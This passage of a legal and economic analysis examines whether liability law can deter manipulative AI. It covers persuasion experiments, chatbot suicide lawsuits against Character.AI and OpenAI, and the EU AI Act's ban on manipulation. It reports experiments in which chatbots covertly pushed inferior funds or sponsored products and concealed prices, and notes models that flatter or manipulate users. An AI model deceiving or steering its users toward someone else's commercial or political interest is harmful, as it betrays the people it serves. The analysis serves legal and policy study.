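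The analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. This is evidence that the agent had a large influence, but the 15% does not measure awareness, because an analyst can know that the agent swayed her and still give only technical reasons for her choice. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or merely went along. KIberblick notes that the team registered its analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had begun. An effect this large is still very unlikely to be due to chance.

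Neither of the analysts' options was wrong, so nobody was harmed. The study is still relevant to lawsuits, because a plaintiff has to explain how she came to her decision. If she sincerely gives the assistant's arguments as her own reasons, the company's lawyers can quote her as evidence that she made the decision independently.

Warning people in advance has done little in these experiments. The labels in the e-book study roughly doubled the detection score but produced no statistically significant reduction in persuasion. *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (Evidence Investor, 2026) describes an experiment in which 3,700 people chose between two index funds, one of which paid more in every possible outcome. A chatbot instructed to promote the worse fund cut the share of correct choices from 64% to 34%. Telling people that the bank had a financial interest in their choice made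 no difference. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) uses research on biased AI to reach the same conclusion about warnings. A disclosure may still help a victim in a later lawsuit, because she would know whom to suspect, but it could equally help the company, which can say that it told her.

None of these experiments measures P(notice) outside the laboratory. They may overstate it, because asking people whether they saw any bias can make them suspicious, and in ordinary life nobody asks. They may also understate it, because someone who uses the same assistant for a year has more chances to notice bias than someone who uses it for an hour. The invented 0.2 is close to the 22.3% who reported bias in the e-book study, but the real figure could be lower if companies try harder to avoid notice.

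### Tracing the influence to a system

A victim who suspects manipulation must still find out what manipulated her and who is responsible. The employee in the password case thinks she dealt with a man from the IT department. A voter who exchanged messages with a volunteer may never learn that the volunteer was software. Even a user who knows she is talking to a chatbot often sees only the deployer's name, not that of the underlying model's developer.

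Evidence is also harder to collect than for ordinary advertising. A misleading television advertisement is the same for every viewer, so a competitor or journalist can record it. An assistant has a different conversation with each customer, and usually only the customer and the company can read it. The customer's transcript shows that the assistant recommended a blender, but not that its instructions favoured that blender. Salvi and colleagues note that such a system is hard to audit without access to its objectives and logs.

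Outsiders can test how a model responds to a commercial incentive. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models in situations where the user's interests conflicted with the company's. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much as the alternative in 83% of cases, and GPT 5.1 interrupted purchases with sponsored options in 94%. Some models concealed prices, which would make it harder for buyers to notice a loss. But such tests can't show that a particular shop gave its model a commercial incentive, which a plaintiff suing the shop needs to know.

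Harm is easier to trace to a companion chatbot than to most other persuasive AI, because users know which product they talked to and their phones may hold months of messages.

### Losses too small to sue over

Suppose a shopping assistant steers two million buyers to the worse of two blenders and each loses $40. The total harm is $80 million, but a buyer with a 30% chance of winning a lawsuit would recover only $12 on average. If a suit costs $5,000, only someone who has lost more than about $16,700 has a financial reason to sue at those odds.

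The assumption that a tenth of the victims who trace their loss will sue is therefore far too high here. Even if q were 0.003, the company would pay $40 to each of 6,000 buyers, or $240,000 in all, while a commission of $10 on each blender would bring in $20 million. Each buyer has good reason not to sue, so the company still has an incentive to cause the harm.

The maker of the better blender may also have lost enough to sue. If it would have earned $15 on each lost sale, it is $30 million worse off. It knows the market and can pay testers to question the assistant. American federal law allows a business to sue over false or misleading advertising that costs it sales. But an assistant can steer people by what it emphasises, without making a misleading statement that would support such a claim. The manufacturer would also be suing for its own lost profits, so the case would not cover the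 buyers' $80 million.

### Harms without a claimant

Even a small private loss falls on a particular person, but the harm in an election may not. Suppose a candidate wins by 15,000 votes after an AI system used false claims to persuade 10,000 of her opponent's supporters to switch to her. Without those switches, she would have lost by 5,000.

The voters who switched have lost no money and may be pleased with the result. Those who voted for her opponent have a complaint, but they share it with everyone else on the losing side, and American federal courts generally refuse to hear complaints that citizens hold in common. The opponent may be able to contest the result, but an election contest decides who takes office and does not make an AI company pay for what its system did.

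Gabriel Weil, a law professor who wants liability to be the centrepiece of AI governance, acknowledges in *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) that the use of AI to spread misinformation or interfere with elections is unlikely to give rise to a claim. He attributes this to harms that are structural, meaning that they affect how a society works, and to chains of causes too long for a court to follow. Combining claims helps when many people have small ones, since two million claims of $40 add up to $80 million, but it doesn't help when individuals have no claim to combine.

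Economists use much of the same reasoning to explain why governments regulate pollution. Smoke from a factory may slightly raise the risk of illness for everyone in a city. No resident can tell whether the factory caused her asthma, and few would sue over a slightly higher risk. Pollution can also damage things no individual owns, such as the fish in a river. American law deals with part of that problem by letting federal, state and tribal governments sue as trustees for damage to natural resources and spend the money on restoring them.

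A legislature could appoint a trustee to sue over harm to elections, but it would be hard to say what the trustee should restore or how much that would cost. If the government were the trustee, the winners of the disputed election might control the lawsuit.

The comparison with pollution explains why liability is weak here, but it gives weaker support for the idea that regulation would be strong. Inspectors can measure soot and nobody wants to breathe it, whereas voters want information and arguments and disagree about which arguments are misleading. A regulator of political persuasion would have to judge messages that one party considers manipulation and the other considers the truth.

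### Class actions

In a class action, one or a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. This could make the blender case worth bringing, since lawyers who took a quarter of $80 million would earn $20 million. Fewer victims would also need to notice the manipulation. If each of two million buyers had an independent one-in-a-million chance of spotting it, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 86%. The real chances aren't independent, because a design that deceives one buyer will probably deceive others too. But a single employee could alert the whole class by leaking the assistant's instructions.

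Companies can block class actions through their terms of service, many of which require customers to take disputes individually to a private arbitrator. The US Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a dispute over about $30 in sales tax on a phone that the company had advertised as free. Two years later, in *American Express v. Italian Colors Restaurant*, it enforced a ban on class proceedings even though the merchants argued that proving their claims would cost each of them more than they could recover.

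Some law firms respond by filing thousands of arbitrations at once. This puts pressure on a company that has agreed to pay the fees, but each case still needs a client who knows she has a claim, so it does not help people who haven't noticed the harm. Arbitration clauses also bind only people who have accepted them, so they would not normally stop the employee in the password case from suing the developer of a model she never signed up to use.

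Even without an arbitration clause, an American court allows a class action for damages only if it finds that the questions common to the class outweigh the individual ones. Whether an assistant had a hidden instruction to favour one blender is a common question, even if the assistant worded its advice differently for each buyer. Common questions are harder to establish if a model learned to flatter people during training and flattered each user differently. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court also held that every class member who receives damages must have suffered a concrete harm. Someone who would have bought the same blender anyway has not clearly suffered one. In the e-book experiment, more than a fifth of participants chose a sponsored book from the search page without any persuasion.

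The European Union relies less on individual victims coming forward to sue. A 2020 directive requires member states to let approved bodies, such as consumer associations, seek compensation on behalf of groups of consumers. An association with enough money and expertise could test AI shopping assistants before any buyer complained.

### Suits by attorneys general

An American state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, can sue companies under consumer protection law without showing a personal loss, and isn't normally bound by customers' arbitration agreements. The office can also demand documents before suing, which could include the assistant's hidden instructions. This makes the harm much easier to trace than it is for a buyer with a transcript.

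California's unfair competition law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If each misleading recommendation counted as a violation, two million of them would carry a maximum penalty of $5 billion, although a court would be unlikely to impose close to that much.

An attorney general still needs a reason to investigate. The office has limited staff and relies heavily on complaints, news reports and whistle-blowers, and satisfied buyers do not complain. The election case is also politically difficult, because voters elect most state attorneys general, and one who sued over messages that had helped the other party would look partisan whatever the evidence.

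A suit for civil penalties also differs from liability because the deceptive act triggers it, and the state may not need to show that anyone lost money. It is more like fining a hotel for having no sprinklers than making it pay damages after a fire. If the attorney general instead seeks compensation for buyers, the court has to work out what they lost, which brings back many of the difficulties of a private suit.

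### Multiplying damages

Courts can also raise damages to h/q, the harm divided by the probability that it leads to a successful claim, to make up for the claims that never succeed, as Polinsky and Shavell (1998) propose in *Punitive Damages*. If q is 0.003, each award would be about 333 times the harm.

Whether a firm could pay the damages depends on how the claims arise. If 6,000 of the two million blender buyers win separate suits, each should receive about $13,300 for a loss of $40. A company with $100 million could pay the total of $80 million. But if the manipulation either stays secret or is revealed to all the buyers at once, there is a 0.3% chance of a single judgment covering everyone, and that judgment would have to be about $26.7 billion.

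A company with $1 billion cannot pay that much, so it would act as if the harm were 0.3% of its assets, or $3 million, instead of $80 million. For a start-up with $50 million, the figure is $150,000. Some of the largest AI developers could pay the full sum, but a very small chance of a ruinous judgment may not influence a manager who expects to leave before it arrives.

Large awards also raise q, because few people would sue for $40 but many would for $13,300. If everyone who had traced the harm sued, q would rise from 0.003 to 0.03 and the right award would fall to about $1,330. A court that kept using the old multiplier would make the company pay ten times the harm, which might drive a useful assistant off the market. To avoid this, the court needs a good estimate of q, but it can count only successful claims, not the harms that nobody noticed. Experiments could give a rough estimate of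 how often people notice harm, though in the e-book study this figure changed by about a third when the researchers changed one instruction.

American constitutional law also limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will be lawful. At nine times, the total award is ten times the harm, so with q at 0.003 the company expects to pay only 3% of the harm it causes. The Court has said that higher ratios may be allowed where an injury is hard to detect. A federal appeals court relied on that exception in *Mathias v. Accor* (2003), when it upheld awards to two hotel guests bitten by bedbugs of $186,000 each in punitive damages and $5,000 each in compensation. That ratio of 37 to 1 is exceptional, and it would make the company's expected payment equal the harm only if q were about 0.026.

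Weil suggests a related use of punitive damages for disasters too large for any company to pay for. Courts would add the damages in "near miss" cases, where the same danger had caused a smaller harm that a company could pay for. He concedes that this fails if no such smaller harm comes first. Hidden manipulation of shoppers might produce a near-miss case if one of them lost a large sum and found out why. Such a case is harder to imagine for manipulation of voters, since even a voter who discovers it has no financial loss for a court to multiply.

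## Proving that the AI caused the harm

A victim who has noticed a harm, traced it to a company and decided to sue must still prove that the AI system caused it. In the hypothetical calculation of q, three in ten of these victims succeed. That share may be too high for most kinds of manipulation, because courts developed their tests of causation largely for collisions, fires and poisons, where the injury does not depend on a decision by the victim.

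### But-for cause, proximate cause and the standard of proof

A but-for cause is something without which the harm would not have happened. In a negligence case, courts apply this test to the careless part of the defendant's conduct. *Causation and Foreseeability* (Ben-Shahar, 1997), a survey of the economic literature, gives the example of a stadium fence that should be ten feet high but is only nine. If a ball crosses between nine and ten feet and injures someone, the owner must pay, since a proper fence would have stopped it. The owner is not liable for a ball that crosses at twelve feet, because it would have cleared a proper fence too. Similarly, if the family in the companion case complains that the chatbot never referred the user to a crisis line, they must show that a referral would probably have kept him from harming himself.

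Proximate cause limits liability to harms closely enough connected to the wrong. Ben-Shahar describes an 1899 case in which a tree fell on a speeding streetcar. At a lower speed, the streetcar would have been somewhere else when the tree fell, so the speeding was a but-for cause. But speeding doesn't make a streetcar more likely to meet a falling tree, and the court did not treat it as a legal cause.

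In an American civil case, the plaintiff must show that causation is more likely than not, meaning a probability above 50%. A plaintiff with a 51% case normally recovers her whole loss, while one with a 49% case recovers nothing.

### The decision between the conversation and the injury

To apply the but-for test to persuasion, a court has to work out what a person would have decided after a different conversation, or none. No examination can show which argument changed someone's mind in the way that a pathologist can find asbestos fibres in a lung. The buyer of the inferior blender may have chosen it for its colour. Her testimony may be sincere but wrong, like that of the analysts who gave an AI agent's arguments as their own reasons. Ballots are secret, so a court could not confirm how a voter voted. After a suicide, the person who knew most about the decision cannot testify.

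The person's decision also makes proximate cause harder to show. Courts often hold that a free and deliberate act by someone other than the defendant breaks the chain between a wrong and an injury, and many have applied this rule to suicide. A California appeals court set out the exceptions in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960). If the defendant meant to cause serious distress, the family can recover when that distress was a substantial factor in the suicide. If the defendant was merely negligent, the family must show that the negligence caused a mental illness that left the person unable to control the impulse to commit suicide. A developer who only wanted to make an agreeable companion would fall under the negligence rule, which is harder for the family to satisfy.

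Proof that the AI manipulated the user can help the plaintiff establish causation. A manipulated decision is not fully free, which weakens the company's argument that the user's choice broke the chain of causation. Rational persuasion doesn't weaken that argument, even when it causes as much harm.

Courts accept that words can cause decisions. A victim of fraud has to show that she relied on a false statement, but not that it was her only reason for acting. In 2019 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who had urged her boyfriend to kill himself and told him to go on when he hesitated. Her text messages were central to the case against her.

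### The probability of causation

When nothing about an individual shows what caused her illness, courts in toxic-exposure cases often rely on statistics. Let RR be the rate of the illness among people exposed to a substance divided by the rate among people who were not. The probability that the exposure caused a given exposed person's illness is then

1 − 1/RR

Suppose 10 in every 1,000 unexposed workers fall ill, compared with 30 in every 1,000 exposed workers, a relative risk (RR) of 3. Ten of the 30 would have fallen ill anyway, so the chance that the exposure made any one of them ill is 20 in 30, or 67%. This chance passes 50% only if the exposure more than doubles the rate of illness (RR above 2). In 1995 a federal appeals court applied this doubling test in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a case about whether a drug for morning sickness caused birth defects. Other courts treat doubling as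 a guide and let plaintiffs add evidence of their own.

The formula assumes that the exposure itself accounts for the difference in rates, which is doubtful when lonely or distressed people are more likely to use a companion chatbot. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Many of them would have been at high risk without a chatbot. The formula also assumes that the claimant resembles the people in the study, that the exposure did not simply bring forward an outcome that would have happened later, and that it did not prevent the outcome in anyone.

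In the election case, suppose that the conversations raise support for a candidate from 50% to 53%. RR is then 1.06, and the chance that the conversations won over any given supporter is 3 in 53, or just under 6%. If the campaign reaches a million voters, 530,000 of them support the candidate, and 30,000 of those do so because of the AI system. A large randomised trial could establish the total number won over beyond serious doubt, but any given supporter would probably have supported the candidate anyway.

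This figure assumes that the conversations drove no supporters away. If they won over ten voters in every 100 and drove away seven, support would still rise from 50% to 53%, but ten of the 53 supporters, or 19%, would have changed their minds because of the AI system. Based on the two totals alone, this share could be anywhere from 6% to 94%.

A high starting rate can also make the doubling test impossible to pass. If half the voters already support a candidate, a system that converted every opponent would raise support to 100%. RR would be 2 and the probability of causation exactly 50%, which falls short of "more likely than not". A voter would then need evidence about herself, such as a message sent the day before in which she promised her vote to the other candidate. She could then be compared with other committed opponents, few of whom would have switched on their own.

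### Persuasion experiments and the doubling test

Some published experiments on AI persuasion do pass the test. The table applies the formula to the results of four of them.

| Experiment | Outcome | Rate in comparison group | Rate with persuasive AI | RR | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabour and colleagues, emotional problems | Moved to a bad option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 3.3 | 70% |
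| Salvi and colleagues, open persuasion | Chose a sponsored e-book | 22.4% | 61.2% | 2.7 | 63% |
| Sabour and colleagues, financial problems | Moved to a bad option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 2.2 | 54% |
| Salvi and colleagues, hidden persuasion | Chose a sponsored e-book | 22.4% | 40.7% | 1.8 | 45% |
| Index funds, described by Evidence Investor | Chose the worse fund | 36% | 66% | 1.8 | 45% |
| Herdagdelen and colleagues | Chose the agent's side | 50% | 86% | 1.7 | 42% |

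None of the results with an RR above 2 concerns voting, and one of them may not hold. The paper's abstract gives the neutral assistant's rate in the financial problems as 35.8%. If that figure is correct, the RR falls to 1.7 and the result fails. In the e-book experiment, the RR was above 2 only when the AI was not instructed to hide its persuasion. A company that gave such an instruction would therefore make its influence harder to prove and to notice.

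The result also depends on the comparison group. The first e-book figure compares the persuasive chatbot with a search page. A company could argue that the proper comparison is a chatbot that only shows sponsored books first. With that chatbot, 26.8% of participants chose a sponsored book, so RR would be 2.3 and the probability 56%. As with the stadium fence, the right comparison depends on what the company could properly have done instead.

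Odds ratios are easily mistaken for rate ratios, but they are usually larger. Odds are the number of people who did something divided by the number who did not. Among the analysts, a rise from 50% to 86% takes the odds from 1:1 to about 6:1, so the odds ratio is about 6, while the rate ratio is only 1.7. A claimant who put the odds ratio into the formula would get a probability of 84% instead of 42% and would win a case that should fail. The Standard's report on the experiment by Sabour and colleagues made the same mistake.

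### Remedies from toxic-exposure law

Under the 50% rule, a company can cause a lot of harm and never pay for any of it. Suppose ten million people use the shopping assistant. Three million of them would have bought the worse blender anyway, but the assistant's hidden instruction raises that number to five million. RR is therefore 1.67, and the probability of causation is 40%. The assistant has cost two million buyers $40 each, $80 million in total, but none of the five million can show that the instruction probably caused her to buy the worse blender.

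Proportional liability would make the company pay every buyer 40% of her loss. Five million payments of $16 come to $80 million, which equals the harm the company caused. In work from 1985 that Ben-Shahar surveys, Shavell argues that this gives companies the right incentive to take care. The 50% rule gives them too little incentive when the probability that they caused the harm is always below 50%. When it is always above 50%, strict liability makes them pay for harm they did not cause, which may drive a useful product off the market.

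The main argument against proportional liability is that its awards are, on average, further from the correct amount than awards under the 50% rule. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a defendant caused a $100 loss. If the court awards nothing, as the 50% rule requires, it is wrong by $100 in 40% of such cases, an average error of $40. If it awards $40, as proportional liability requires, it is wrong by $60 in 40% of cases and by $40 in the rest, an average of $48. Shavell replies that the aim should be to reduce accidents, and that these errors matter only if they change how companies behave. That seems the better view for a product with millions of users. But proportional liability also costs more to run, because it allows more claims against more defendants and requires courts to estimate an exact probability in each.

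Ben-Shahar also reports a worry that plaintiffs will investigate less if they can recover something without passing a high threshold. This matters less for AI, because the company holds the logs and could compare users who received the hidden instruction with users who did not. One proposal in the survey, by Ariel Porat and Alex Stein, would make whoever could best have prevented the uncertainty pay for it. An assistant's operator would then have to keep usable records or pay for harms that nobody can trace.

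Market-share liability divides the loss among manufacturers according to how much each of them sold. The California Supreme Court adopted it in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), after daughters of women who had taken the drug DES in pregnancy could not find out which company had made their mothers' pills. The drawback, according to Ben-Shahar's survey, is that each company pays the full cost of its own precautions while its competitors share the savings. The rule also fits persuasion poorly, because DES makers sold much the same product, whereas chatbots differ in how they talk to people. And a user generally knows which chatbot she used, but can't show that it changed her decision.

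Liability for creating risk goes further and does not require any harm to have occurred. In the blender case, the assistant raised each user's chance of a $40 loss by 20 percentage points, so the company would owe $8 to each of its ten million users, again $80 million in total. But most of the money would go to people who lost nothing, the actual victims would recover a fifth of their loss, and hardly anyone would sue for $8. Ben-Shahar cites several economists who think that safety regulation may handle such cases better. None of the three remedies works in the election case, because the voters lost no money.

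### Chatbot cases in American courts

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* went further than most early chatbot suits but ended without a finding on causation. Megan Garcia sued in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. He had spent months talking to invented characters on the app Character.AI. According to a summary by her lawyers at Tech Justice Law Project, the complaint described his suicide as the predictable result of manipulation by those characters.

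On 21 May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of the case to continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. On causation, she reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. She also accepted Garcia's statement that she would have kept her son off the app if she had been warned. But judges assume at this stage that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so a jury would still have had to decide whether the conversations caused the death.

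No jury ruled on causation, because Garcia agreed in January 2026 to settle with Character Technologies and Google. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The companies also agreed to settle suits in Colorado, New York and Texas (Associated Press, 2026). The filings contained no admission of liability (Fortune, 2026). Settlements count towards q if the companies pay, but they set no precedent for other plaintiffs.

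*Raine v. OpenAI* raises the same issue about ChatGPT. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued in August 2025 and quoted at length from his conversations. OpenAI, relying on the same transcripts, answered that he had thought about suicide for years before using ChatGPT, that ChatGPT had told him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had misused it. The first point is an argument against but-for causation, and the last suggests that his own conduct caused his death.

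In February 2026 the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) put *Raine* and eleven other suits under common management. Five of the first eight concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). By 1 December there were 33 suits, and a central dispute was whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, as The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports. OpenAI says it is a service. If the court finds that it is a product, the families can rely on strict product liability and need not prove carelessness, but they will still have to prove that a defect caused each death.

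California juries decide whether a defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, but it need not be the only cause. This standard suits the plaintiffs in the consolidated California cases against OpenAI, who allege, among other things, that ChatGPT contributed to users' psychological decline (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The but-for test still applies, because conduct is ordinarily not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

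A user's existing distress doesn't necessarily defeat the claim. Ben-Shahar gives the example of an illness that affects 1% of people who only use a product, 4% of people who only smoke and 15% of people who do both. If a smoker who used the product fell ill, there is a 73% chance (11 in 15) that she would have stayed well without the product, and a 93% chance that she would have stayed well without smoking. Both are probably but-for causes, but the percentages add up to more than 100, so they cannot serve directly as shares of the blame. A chatbot and a depressive illness may combine in the same way.

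Transcripts can help by showing the order of events. One of the newest cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father said that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. The suit alleges that ChatGPT introduced existential themes unprompted, before the boy began to express suicidal thoughts, according to the San Francisco Focal. If the logs confirm this, they are evidence against the idea that the chatbot merely reflected what he already felt, but they cannot show what he would have done without it.

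Causation is even harder to prove when a user injures someone else. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*) and that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In another case, a federal judge let a suit over a murder-suicide proceed alongside a similar one in state court, but ruled only on whether the two cases overlapped too much (Courthouse News, *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*).

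State attorneys general have chosen claims that largely avoid the need to prove causation. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. The states also cite some models' tendency to flatter users as evidence that OpenAI worked to manipulate them. A state can often prove deception without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular suicide.

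The families bringing private suits have advantages that most victims of manipulation lack. A death is serious enough to justify a lawsuit, a single family holds the claim, and there is a record of what the chatbot said on a phone or server.

### The European Union's new product liability rules

The European Union has made causation easier to prove in some cases. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, holds manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, expressly including software and AI systems. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers products placed on the market after that date, while the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. Individuals cannot enforce a directive directly against a company, so if a country misses the deadline, claimants there will have to wait for national legislation before they can use the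 new rules.

A claimant who presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, subject to limits that protect trade secrets. If the company fails to comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. If the claimant proves a defect and her injury is of a kind that typically results from it, the court must presume that the defect caused the injury. For example, if a chatbot regularly endorsed users' plans to hurt themselves, a court might presume that this defect caused a user's self-harm.

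A further presumption applies when technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then only has to show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. This could matter a good deal in Germany, where a judge must ordinarily be fully convinced of a fact and a 51% probability is not enough. The company can rebut any of these presumptions, perhaps with evidence that the user was already planning to hurt himself.

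The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised damage to psychological health, so a user who developed diagnosable depression could claim. It does not cover a changed vote or purely financial loss, so the blender buyers could not claim. In the password case, the employer cannot claim because only natural persons can, and its customers cannot claim merely because someone copied their data.

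It is also unclear how the directive will apply to what a chatbot says. Its preamble states that information is not a product. In a 2021 case under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that printing bad health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product, even though a reader was injured by following the advice. A claimant would do better to attack the chatbot's design, much as Garcia did in Florida, than a particular piece of advice.

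The directive's presumptions apply only to product liability. For claims based on fault, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and formally withdrew it later that year. The withdrawal matters little for manipulation claims, because the proposed presumption would have linked a company's fault to the AI system's output but still required the victim to prove that the output led to the injury. The preamble also excluded harm that occurs when a person weighs an AI system's advice and then acts on it. The stated reason was that such harm is no harder to trace than harm from any other human act, but in persuasion cases the hard part is showing why the person acted.

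## Prohibitions on manipulative conduct

Most victims of manipulation will never win a lawsuit, because they don't notice it, lose too little to sue over or can't prove what caused their loss. The law can avoid some of these obstacles by penalising manipulation whether or not it harms anyone.

### Punishing the act instead of the harm

Shavell (1993), in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement*, classifies methods of enforcement partly by when the law intervenes. The law can prevent an act, punish the act or punish the harm that follows. For a reservoir, the corresponding methods would be a fence, a fine for dumping waste in the water, and damages for people who drank the contaminated water.

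A penalty for the act can deter people who are too poor to fear a penalty for harm. Shavell imagines an act that is worth $50 to the person who commits it and has a 10% chance of causing $1,000 of harm. If he pays only when harm occurs, the threat matches his gain only if he has at least $500 to lose, since 10% of $500 is $50. If he is certain to pay a fine for the act, he needs only $50. The example can be extended to cases where punishment is uncertain. Let b be the benefit of the act, p the chance that it causes harm, q the chance that the harm leads to a successful claim, and d the chance that the authorities detect and punish the act. To be deterred, he must have assets of at least

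b/(p × q) under a penalty for harm

b/d under a penalty for the act

The penalty for the act therefore works on poorer offenders whenever d is greater than p × q.

The main drawback of punishing acts rather than harm is that the state must know which acts are dangerous. Shavell's example is a live wire left exposed. If the state can't tell how likely anyone is to step on it, an injury provides evidence of the danger. Punishing acts also creates more work for courts. Shavell guesses that they would face at least a thousand times as many cases if they dealt with all the careless behaviour that might injure someone. Garoupa and Obidzinski, in *The Scope of Punishment*, find that penalties for acts and penalties for harm deter equally well in a simple model, but that penalties for acts fall on more people.

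Safety regulators keep their work manageable by requiring precautions that are clearly worthwhile and easy to check, such as sprinklers in hotels. They don't normally regulate how much wood a hotel keeps in its basement. Manipulation is also hard to check, because whether a remark to a lonely user is manipulative depends on the rest of the conversation.

### The European Union's ban

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Article 5(1)(a) makes it unlawful to market or use an AI system if four elements are present.

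| Element | What an authority must show | When it can show this |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Before release, from instructions, design documents and test conversations |
| Distortion of behaviour | The techniques aim to distort behaviour materially, or have that effect | Before release for an aim; in trials or after release for an effect |
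| Impaired decision | People become appreciably less able to make an informed decision, and so make one they would not otherwise have made | In trials for an average effect; only afterwards for a particular person |
| Significant harm | The decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to | Before release for likely harm; only afterwards for actual harm |

Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It doesn't require any particular technique or an impaired decision, but the system must still distort behaviour, and significant harm must be at least reasonably likely. An authority might establish the exploitation before release if, for example, a company's plans showed that it had designed a chatbot to make children spend money.

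The first draft of the EU's AI Act, from 2021, covered only subliminal techniques, such as images shown too briefly for viewers to notice. *Regulating AI* (Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann, 2023) notes that the evidence that such techniques work is disputed. The European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive techniques in June 2023 without defining either. *Regulating AI* proposed defining deception as giving a person false information on which to base a judgment, and manipulation as distorting how the person judges. The final Act does not define either term, so companies have to rely on its preamble and on guidelines that the European Commission published in February 2025.

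Cohen (2023), in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, criticised the draft for treating some groups as vulnerable and everyone else as safe. Machine learning can find an individual's weak points even if that person belongs to no vulnerable group. The Parliament's version would have met part of this objection by adding "known or predicted personality traits" to the list of vulnerabilities, but the final text omits them. The Commission's guidelines also exclude loneliness as such, because anyone may experience it. A companion chatbot that exploits a lonely adult would therefore have to fall under Article 5(1)(a) to be prohibited, and that provision requires proof of a manipulative technique.

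### Whether the ban must wait for harm

Faraoni, in *Why Generative AI Is Not Cyrano de Bergerac*, objects that an authority can establish the elements of Article 5(1)(a) only after the system has caused harm. He compares this to waiting until someone fires a gun before deciding whether the gun is illegal. The legal scholar Théo Antunes, quoted in the trade publication PPC Land, similarly says that people can often tell "only after the fact" whether an AI system's influence was manipulative.

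Faraoni's objection about harm is too strong. The June 2023 version he was writing about already covered systems "likely to cause" significant harm, and the final text says "reasonably likely", so an authority can act on a forecast of harm. The guidelines also interpret the distortion of behaviour in line with EU consumer law, under which a practice need only be likely to change an average consumer's decision. They don't require proof that anyone at the company wanted to manipulate people. A model may have learned manipulative techniques from its training data or because human raters rewarded them.

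His objection is more convincing for the impaired decision. The article refers to techniques "causing" people to take a decision they would not have taken otherwise. Before release, the nearest evidence is a trial in which volunteers talk to the system and a comparison group does not. A trial can show that decisions change on average, but the authority must then argue that a small, harmless change in the laboratory implies significant harm outside it, and the company can dispute each step. The guidelines don't settle such disputes. The Bundesnetzagentur describes them as non-binding and says each case needs its own assessment.

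The requirement of significant harm also narrows the ban. Self-harm by the user of a companion chatbot would clearly qualify. A $40 loss on a blender probably would not, but the guidelines treat the scale of a harm as a relevant factor, so an authority could argue that if two million buyers each lost $40, the total of $80 million is significant for the group. *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, an article by academics on the OECD's AI policy website, argued during the drafting that many small influences can add up to a serious one and that the law should recognise harm to people's time and autonomy. The final text doesn't list harm to time or autonomy. The ban therefore excludes process harm unless significant outcome harm is at least likely to follow.

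### Enforcement and the 2026 amendment

Companies that breach Article 5 face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes supervision as highly fragmented and decentralised, which makes such fines less certain. Authorities have also used other laws against companion chatbots. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika €5 million for breaches of privacy law, including a lack of effective age checks.

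*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million. These powers enforce the separate duties of providers of general-purpose models. They could still help address manipulation, because an evaluation may reveal how a model behaves before anyone complains about a product built on it.

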